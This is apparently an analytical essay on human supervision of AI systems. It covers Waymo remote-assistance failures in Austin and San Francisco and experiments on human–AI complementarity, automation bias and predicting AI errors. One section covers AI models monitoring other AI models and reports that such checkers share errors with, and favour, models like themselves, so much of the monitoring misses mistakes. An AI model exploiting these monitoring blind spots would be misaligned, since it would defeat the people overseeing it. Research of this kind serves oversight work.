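The assistant gave a wrong answer, but we don't know why. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, although the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) suggests it has. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until it is published, the following explanations are all speculative.

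The assistant may not have had a good view. The stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo, but passing vehicles could have hidden them, and a flashing light can look dark in a single frame. The NTSB has not described what was on the assistant's screen. Senator Edward Markey's office asks in a report on remote assistance whether the picture was out of date. An ordinary delay seems an unlikely explanation, because Waymo puts the median delay at about 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres, but a frozen picture could be a more plausible one.

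The question may also have confused the assistant. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and answering it requires knowing which vehicle "this" means. Someone who looked at the wrong vehicle could reasonably have answered "No". The question also wasn't about whether it was safe to go, but the car went after receiving the answer.

Other traffic may also have misled the assistant. Four vehicles had passed the bus by the time the assistant answered, which could have suggested that the bus's signals were off. If so, the human drivers' errors contributed to the assistant's. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles also prompted the car's question, but the NTSB did not make that connection.

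Or the assistant may have hurried, but the NTSB doesn't give times for the question and the answer, so we can't tell how long the assistant looked. Expectation could have had a similar effect. If this question mostly comes up for buses with their signals off, assistants may come to expect "No", just as people searching for rare targets come to expect to find nothing.

Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's advice, but none of this explains why the car accepted the answer. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a car might accept bad advice. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. Before the answer, the odds are 9 to 1 that the signals are active. A "No" divides those odds by 49, which lowers the probability to about 16%.

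The signals would then probably be off, but a 16% chance that they are active is still a good reason to wait. Waiting delays the car by a few seconds, while driving on could kill a child. A better rule would require stronger evidence to pass a school bus than to stay stopped, for instance by having a second assistant agree before the car passes.

### San Francisco: more questions than assistants could answer

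On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) described the day to California's Public Utilities Commission.

| Approximate time | What happened |
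|---|---|
| Noon | Signals begin to fail, and cars cross the dark intersections without notable trouble |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed their usual volume, and replies slow down |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and tries to get cars parked or back to the depot |

Supervision broke down because the assistants' answers came too late. The cars mostly read the dark traffic lights correctly, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The assistants had no obvious difficulty recognizing them either, since almost anyone can see that a traffic light is off.

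Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which fits the remaining 4%. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as vehicles. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

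According to SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power failure. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

A team that is normally large enough can fail when a whole fleet meets the same unfamiliar situation, as an invented example shows. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours on average, at unrelated times, and an assistant needs a minute per request. About 6.7 requests arrive each minute, and ten assistants can handle them with an average wait of about three seconds, according to a standard queueing formula.

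Now suppose a blackout makes each moving car ask once every 20 minutes. At first, 40 requests arrive each minute, while ten assistants can answer only ten. The queue grows more slowly as it gets longer, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. With ten assistants and t minutes after the blackout begins, the number of waiting cars is roughly

Q = 600 × (1 − exp(−t/20))

| | Ordinary evening, 10 assistants | Blackout, 10 assistants | Blackout, 20 assistants |
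|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute at the start | 6.7 | 40 | 40 |
| Most requests answered per minute | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cars waiting after half an hour | Fewer than 1 on average | About 470 | About 310 |
| Wait for a car that joins the queue then | About 3 seconds | About 47 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Doubling the staff helps but still leaves more than a third of the fleet waiting. An hour of blackout would add only about 0.02% to the year's requests, so a manager looking at average demand would hardly notice it.

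Reducing the number of requests would work better. If each car were told that the whole district had lost power and sent a request only once every 100 minutes, eight requests would arrive each minute and the original ten assistants could keep up. Waymo chose a similar remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests. It has also added internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution, early in its deployment, and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

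The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers the oldest request first may give a car permission to move while another car, whose request is further down the queue, is still blocking it.

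### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The assistants respond when a car requests information rather than watching the cars continuously. If a similar number were on duty during the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had about 12 cars in the affected area for every assistant worldwide.

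Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A specialized team in the US handles collisions and works with emergency services. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only that team could move a stopped vehicle.

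Most of the comparative information comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In February 2026, Markey sent questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Only Waymo had remote assistants overseas, and it requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than a US one. The companies that gave average delays reported between 100 and 300 milliseconds each way. Tesla said its staff could also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. No federal standards cover these practices, and Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate.

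His office argues that overseas staffing adds risk, partly because Waymo's median delay is 250 milliseconds for assistants abroad and 150 for those in the US. An extra tenth of a second could matter a great deal for steering a car remotely, but not much for answering a question about a stationary bus. A more plausible concern is that assistants abroad may not know local traffic rules. But the assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan, so neither distance nor a foreign licence is a likely explanation.

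All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants intervene, but Waymo's other figures give an upper limit on the time its assistants spend per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 706,000 minutes a week, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so its assistants can't have spent more than about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. That is too little time for anything like continuous remote driving, but enough for a short question on every ride.

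### Attention, a usable view and enough time

To correct a mistake on the road, a supervisor needs more than a low error correlation with the machine. She must also be paying attention, have a usable view and have enough time. We can write the chance that she corrects a mistake as a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(corrects) = P(attends) × P(usable view) × P(enough time) × P(right, given AI wrong)

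The last factor depends on φ. Its values in the table come from the earlier example with 10% error rates (90% if φ is 0, 54% if φ is 0.4). The figures for the other three factors are invented.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Other three factors 95% each | 77% | 46% |
| Other three factors 80% each | 46% | 28% |

A supervisor whose errors overlap with the machine's can therefore catch as many of its mistakes as one whose errors are unrelated, if she works under better conditions. If any factor falls to zero, the others make no difference. In Tempe that factor was attention, at least until the last second. In San Francisco, many answers came too late to keep traffic moving.

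The Tempe crash also shows how much a supervisor's view can matter. In the recordings from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at night found that a person could see much farther than one of these recordings suggested, and a police officer in the same car spotted a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet away. A remote supervisor relying on those recordings, however good at recognizing pedestrians, would have had far less time to react than a driver looking through the windshield.

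The operator had driven the dry, lit road many times and would have had little reason for concern, so the crash is consistent with the argument that drivers better know when to watch closely if the system makes errors similar to their own. But it is weak evidence, because her phone was streaming throughout the trip and she might have missed a difficult scene too.

### The corrections that go unreported

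These cases came to public attention because supervision failed. The NTSB investigates crashes and violations, and the city held a hearing because cars had blocked its streets. If an operator brakes for a pedestrian the software mislabelled, or an assistant correctly tells a car to stay behind a school bus, outside investigators usually have nothing to look into.

We therefore can't use three failures to estimate how often supervision succeeds. We would see the same three failures whether supervisors had corrected three of six serious mistakes or 2,997 of 3,000. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many mistakes supervisors had a chance to correct, how many they corrected, and how many they introduced themselves, as may have happened in Austin.

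Counting requests for help would be a start, but it wouldn't be enough. Waymo notes that unless an expert reviews each stop, it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received. A car that requests help at a dark traffic signal, gets a "yes" and drives on might have handled the signal correctly without the answer. The count would also miss any car that makes a confident mistake without requesting help.

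## Experiments that combine human and AI judgements

Incident reports leave out most of the mistakes that supervisors had a chance to correct. Experiments can include them, because the researchers know the right answer to every case. The researchers can count how often the person was right, how often the AI was, and how often the two were right together. The cases are mostly texts, medical images and factual questions, so they give only indirect evidence about supervising a car.

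### Pairs that did worse than their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, so on average they failed the usual test of complementarity, which is to outperform both.

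Whether pairing people with AI helped depended largely on which was stronger. The pair did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI outperformed people. A study by Cabrera and colleagues shows both patterns across two tasks with the same interface and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
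|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The scores in the table fit this. On the reviews, people who followed the AI on a random 78% of cases and their own opinion on the rest would also have scored 69%, so there is no sign that the participants could tell good advice from bad. On birds, no random mixture could produce the 90%, because it exceeds both the people's score and the AI's, so those participants must have known at least some of the time which answer to prefer.

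The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks that required choosing between fixed options, as most supervision does. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could be due to chance.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the evidence for generative AI, using AI agents to find experiments, read them and extract the results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. But this analysis and the earlier one share almost no studies, so the overall pattern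 is unlikely to be an accident of selection. Pairs did somewhat better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right, and a typical session had 30 cases and no practice. When the AI explained its answers, human–AI pairs did better than the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations if people got feedback, and worse by 0.31 if they didn't. The 0.30 gain is based on only 24 results and could be zero, and no study had directly compared people with and without feedback.

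### How many AI errors people could correct

A person and an AI working together can fail because the person knows nothing useful or because the pair doesn't use what the person knows. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected the data needed to tell these causes apart. They gave 3,957 questions from eight data sets to 416 online raters and to two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Some questions asked whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, some asked whether a chatbot was being deceptive, and some tested factual knowledge. At least three raters answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

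| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had given it would have scored 78.0%, so the raters' answers could have corrected Sonnet's on 12.7% of all the questions.

The results in the same table are worse for supervision. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, and the raters were right on only 36.7% of those. If their errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5%. Even a committee of three that examined every question would have shared nearly two-thirds of Sonnet's mistakes. The error correlation (φ) was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models.

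Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that both people and AI found difficult, and left out data sets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so the 12.7% isn't an estimate for AI work in general. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 1,886 questions, including some from graduate-level science. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, and the raters' majority vote scored 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

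In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Rishub Jain led or co-led all three of these studies, so they aren't fully independent, though they used different models and mostly different tasks.

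### What happened to the corrections when people saw AI help

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The candidates appeared in random order, and the rater couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred or how confident it was. In the second, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also change Gemini's answers. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts further or assembled a final answer for the rater to review.

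In the table, the first two rows come from Shi and colleagues. The last two follow from their other figures.

| | Sonnet, raters alone | Sonnet, raters with candidates | Gemini, raters alone | Gemini, raters with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Their accuracy when the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Their accuracy when the model was right | about 76% | about 84% | about 78% | about 89% |
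| Error correlation (φ) with the model | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, and it rose with Gemini's help. But of the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, raters working alone answered about 500 correctly, while raters shown candidates answered only about 280 correctly. In the last row, the assisted raters' errors overlapped with the model's as much as another AI's errors would have. A company that hires people because they make different errors from its AI can lose most of that advantage by showing them the AI's work.

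Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate study and had no record of assigning people at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the unassisted ones in other ways. Less capable raters would explain the fall on questions the model got wrong, but not the rise on questions it got right. The help itself more naturally explains both. The table also compares raters with the answer each model gave when tested alone, which wasn't always the advice the raters saw. On two data sets, the models could search the web when tested but not when helping.

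Small errors in the analysis can also reverse such a result. In one data set, the unassisted condition included leftover answers from earlier tests, which gave it about seven votes per question instead of three. More votes make a majority more accurate, so unassisted people looked better than they were until the researchers removed the extra answers.

Results on three kinds of question show how the corrections were lost. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who picked a candidate chose the right one. On questions about cultures around the world, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work rather than adding their own. Raters' accuracy at spotting dangerous plans described in detail fell from 89.7% when they worked alone to 81.2% with candidates and 84.9% with subtasks.

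Both methods still raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. But candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on factual questions that call for a web search. Perhaps seeing a plausible answer stopped people from looking for a better one.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call one likely cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own correct judgement. A person with automation bias looks at the case but accepts the machine's wrong answer, whereas the operator in Tempe, who wasn't looking at the road, showed automation complacency. Automation bias also differs from correlation neglect, because a person can defer to an AI without counting any evidence twice.

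Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help lead to it. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people and gave them sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work.

When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate, compared with 71% for those working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. Raters who saw the verdict and the AI's confidence, but not its reasoning, had a similar drop in accuracy when the verdict was wrong.

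The group that saw only the search results and the passages the AI had selected as evidence did better. They were 79% accurate when the AI's verdict was right and 64% when it was wrong, compared with 71% and 62% for people working alone. The second difference is too small to mean much, but the help did no harm. A quotation from a website can still be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

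Seeing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts side by side neither misled raters nor helped them. Jain and colleagues think the raters may have ignored the arguments.

These results compare groups, so we can't tell whether any particular rater gave up a correct opinion, as the definition of automation bias requires. They may also depend on the raters' experience. By a later round, the same pool of raters had improved their individual accuracy without help from 75% to 83%. Evidence alone no longer made a difference, and the full version with verdict and confidence made them worse overall.

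Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. So people gained mainly by copying correct answers, but unlike Shi's raters, they didn't correct fewer of the model's mistakes after seeing its answers. They may have had little room to do worse, because without help they were right on only 28.4% of these questions. The comparison also covered just 122 questions.

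### Choosing between two answers

If showing people the AI's answer is risky, a company can collect both answers separately and have a program choose between them. The program has to choose people's answers on the right questions. In Shi and colleagues' data, using the raters' answers on a random half of the questions would have corrected half of the 12.7% that only the raters got right, but it would also have introduced errors on half of the 15.5% that only Sonnet got right. Accuracy would have been 1.4 points lower than with Sonnet alone.

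An obvious way to choose between human and AI judgements is to use the AI's confidence. Jain and colleagues had their AI check each sentence 50 times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. When this was 62% or lower, they used the human majority vote instead. Accuracy over all sentences rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the human raters could see the AI's evidence. They picked the 62% threshold because it worked about best on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of thresholds beat the AI alone.

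Combining human and AI judgements gained almost nothing in the broader studies. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, testing several rules for choosing between the human and the AI in each. Even when they kept whichever rule did best on the test questions, the result averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the human or AI was better alone. The best rule in Xu and colleagues' study improved on the AI by 0.4 points.

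Confidence worked for fact-checking. It did not work elsewhere, partly because it was a poor guide to the models' errors. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and Gemini's had 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the AUROC was about 0.5, so the model's confidence carried almost no information about whether its answer was right.

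Choosing between a person's answer and the AI's also requires a sign that the person is right, not just a warning that the AI may be wrong. The AI's low confidence gave that sign on the fact-checking task because it identified sentences that people judged better than the AI did. It can't do so where the same questions are hard for both.

### Letting people answer first

The hybrid confirmation tree combines human and AI judgements without needing a measure of confidence. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It used ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer,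 colonoscopy, faked videos and criminal rearrest. The researchers simulated the tree by combining answers that people had given without help.

The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. If p is a person's accuracy, a is the AI's and all errors are unrelated, the tree's accuracy is

p·a + p·(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

The three terms cover the cases where the first two judges are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. The last two terms have an extra factor of p because the tie-breaker must also be right.

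We can use the averages that Berger and colleagues report to roughly reconstruct what happens to 100 cases. The table assumes that people who already agree with the AI don't change their minds.

| First judgements | Cases | Right in the end, with advice | Right in the end, with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |
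| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 77 |

The tree does better because people tend to stick with their own answers. Those who disagreed with the AI's advice changed their minds only 34% of the time when it was right, whereas a tie-breaker with no position to defend sided with it 71% of the time. The people who disagreed had usually formed an opinion before they saw the advice, while many of Shi's and Jain's raters may not have, which could explain the apparent conflict with the findings on automation bias.

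The third row matters more to a supervisor than the total. Of the AI's 23 errors, people with advice corrected about ten and the tree about six. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, although people were right on about 69% of cases overall. The cases the AI gets wrong are evidently harder for people too, which is why the tree scores about 77% here rather than the 81% the formula gives for these accuracies. The AI's own accuracy in this reconstruction is also 77%, so on average the tree made up for the accuracy lost through advice but did little better than the AI alone.

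The tree can't catch the errors in the fourth row, where the first person and the AI are both wrong, because nobody reviews a case once they agree. In these two-answer tasks, such cases made up about 10% of the total and more than 40% of the AI's errors. A company could send a random sample of the agreed cases to a second person, but that would cost more.

Tie-breakers add to the human work, since they were needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. The person making the first judgement also has to work on every case from scratch. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping scarce experts for the second position. The tree also requires people who are competent at the task. It did worse than some forms of explained advice on hotel reviews, where people alone were 51% accurate.

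Combining separate judgements has a good record where both sides are skilled. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and models made systematically different errors.

### Using one AI to check another

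Many developers have one AI check another's work because people are slow and expensive. The joint-error formula, applied to the correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and each model's overall error rate, implies that Gemini was right on only about a quarter of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. This suggests that a check by Gemini would miss most of Sonnet's errors. The committees of raters were right on 37%. Although the two models come from different companies, their errors were not independent.

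Catching a quarter of the errors may still be useful, because a model can check every output. If a company can afford to have people check only a tenth of its AI's outputs, chosen at random, they will catch about 4% of the errors.

The checker may also mark too generously, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They had nine language models judge many other models' answers to hard exam questions without seeing the solutions. To measure how alike two models were, they extended error consistency (κ) to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to take the models' probabilities into account.

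AI judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them. This is partly fair, because accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve high marks. But after allowing for accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 72B marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Meta's Llama 70B as 67% correct, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model had scored 41%.

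Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The models they studied date from 2024. If the trend has continued, AI checkers have become better at the task, but the errors that remain have become harder for them to catch.

### Trying to make an AI err differently

Could developers simply ask a model to think differently from people? Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, tried this on forecasts. They first asked when a person can be certain of gaining from an AI whose quality she doesn't know. If she knew its record exactly, almost any new information in its forecasts would help her. If she doesn't, she can guarantee an improvement only if

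γ < δ × (1 − ρ²)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and ρ is the correlation between her own forecasts and the truth. Negatively correlated errors always satisfy the condition, provided the AI's forecasts contain some information. If the errors are positively correlated, the better her forecasts are, the less her errors can overlap with the AI's. γ has to be below 75% of δ when ρ = 0.5, and below 19% when ρ = 0.9.

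Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Human and AI errors were positively correlated in both data sets, at 0.96 for questions about world events and economic data, and 0.22 for the results of social-science experiments. They tried telling the AI to correct for likely human errors or argue against the obvious view, among other instructions. Of 12 combinations of instruction and task, only one made the correlation negative. That instruction, to be contrarian about the social-science experiments, moved the correlation to −0.34 but also made the AI forecasts less accurate.

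The 0.96 is probably too high to take at face value. Everyone's forecast misses an unpredictable event in the same direction, so some of the overlap comes from the events themselves rather than a shared way of thinking. The human forecasts in that data set also had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give. Something about the data may have made people and models look wrong together. The social-science result is more believable, and it shows some overlap, but much less.

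### From reading tasks to split-second supervision

In these experiments, as in the image-recognition results, people's errors overlap with a model's less than two models' errors overlap with each other. This pattern now holds across enough materials, including noisy pictures to be named and chatbots to be judged for honesty, that it probably applies to road scenes as well.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. In most of these studies the AI was wrong in between an eighth and a third of cases, partly because researchers look for tasks with room for improvement. A car's software makes many more decisions and gets far fewer of them wrong. If it erred once in 10,000 decisions, a supervisor who wrongly disputed just 1% of its correct decisions would raise about 100 false alarms for every real error, even if the rarity of errors had no effect on her attention.

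A rater must also answer every question, whereas a driver who does nothing has in effect accepted the car's decision. The people who rejected good advice had an opinion of their own to defend. A driver on a quiet road may not have formed an opinion, so she is likely to follow the car's mistakes more often than those people followed the AI's.

Other differences help her. She sees the road and usually not the software's label for it, so her situation is closer to Jain and colleagues' evidence-only condition than to the conditions that misled people. A remote assistant who reads a question about a school bus is closer to the raters who saw candidate answers.

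Some methods are too slow for urgent decisions. The fact-checkers spent minutes on each sentence, and a second person has time to break a tie over a stopped vehicle but not over a car that is about to hit something. Measuring the benefit takes even longer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so a supervisor can't use it to decide whom to trust in the moment. Researchers also know little about whether it lasts when the software or the cases change, so the operator of a fleet that gets new software every few weeks would have to keep measuring it.

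When there is a second or less to act, only another machine can check the first, and it will tend to share more of the first machine's errors than a person would. Designers can reduce the shared errors by giving the second machine different sensors or training data. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, was a separate system of this kind.

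## Studies of whether people can predict an AI's failures

The raters in those experiments judged every question the researchers gave them, but many supervisors can't check everything. Someone with time to check a fifth of an AI's outputs has to choose which fifth, and a driver has to decide when to watch closely. Supervisors should benefit most from human-like errors when they make this choice. People who expect a machine to fail where they would struggle will miss its errors on cases that look easy, even errors they could have corrected.

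*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats the difficulty of predicting an AI's failures as an economic problem. A jagged AI answers one question correctly and then fails on another that looks much the same. It can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because users can't tell where it is reliable.

### Learning where an AI fails

Much of this research goes back to a game in Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. Online workers saw a series of objects, such as a small red circle, along with an AI's verdict on whether each was defective. Accepting the verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that always produced the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so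 workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves and could score well only by learning which objects the AI got wrong.

Bansal and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. One worker played a game with an AI that failed on every small circle. The worker learned to overrule it first on small red circles, then on small blue ones and, after about 45 rounds, on small circles of any colour.

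Workers scored higher when a single simple rule described the errors and when the objects had fewer visible features. When the AI failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others, more workers made the best choice as the game went on. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, only about half made the best choice, and they barely improved. Workers in that version also had less to gain by learning, because accepting the AI's verdict on an object that didn't fit the rule earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4.

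Small circles have nothing to do with what people find difficult, so the game shows that people can learn to predict errors quite unlike their own if the pattern is simple and consistent. But it probably overstates this ability, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers and everyone got feedback after each round. A driver whose car fails once in several months has far fewer chances to learn.

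### Updates that move the errors

An update to the AI can make this knowledge obsolete. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play 150 rounds of the same game and raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, an AI that had failed on all blue squares now failed only on small ones. For others, the update introduced errors on objects the AI used to get right. These players scored lower than people whose AI stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when the AI would fail.

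To measure how much of the old behaviour an update preserves, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

In all six comparisons, simple classifiers trained on 5,000 examples predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital or unpaid loans better than earlier versions trained on 200. But compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Where it was 0.40, at least one of the two versions must have been a weak classifier, right on no more than 62.5% of cases.

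A highly accurate system would get a high compatibility score almost automatically. If a car's old and new software each get 99% of cases right and have no errors in common, their compatibility is 0.99, even though everything a driver had learned about the car's failures is now out of date. For a supervisor, it would be more useful to know what share of the new software's errors are ones the old software didn't make. Waymo's cars began driving around stopped school buses after a software release in August 2025. That release would have scored badly on this measure if the company had known about the errors.

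Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a modest penalty made updates more compatible and reduced performance only slightly, while a heavy one could reduce it more.

### What people expect before they have learned

Without much feedback, people have to rely on what they already believe. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests to adults and to ChatGPT 3.5. The adults averaged 67% and ChatGPT 82%. ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

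When 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would answer problems correctly, they expected it to struggle where people do. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, their forecasts for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points, while another group's forecasts for a randomly chosen person fell by 6.5. But ChatGPT's errors were spread evenly across the problems people find easy and hard. If an AI's errors were spread this way, someone who checked the hardest-looking problems would find no more mistakes than if she checked at random, and she would be able to solve fewer of the problems she checked.

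Experience doesn't always correct these beliefs. In another experiment, 117 people each chose 60 times between ChatGPT and a human solver, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. ChatGPT was worse than people on an easy set of problems (66% against 78%) and much better on a hard set (66% against 23%). Afterwards, 34% of those who had worked with a human-like version, which had a name and typed out its answers, chose the AI for both sets, compared with 15% of those to whom the researchers had presented it as a "black box". Some of these people may have had too little evidence, because a 12-point difference is hard to detect from 30 easy problems.

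*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly found that, for decisions an AI makes on a person's behalf, people's forecasts of GPT-4o's choices were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined how people generalize from a single answer by a language model. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task.

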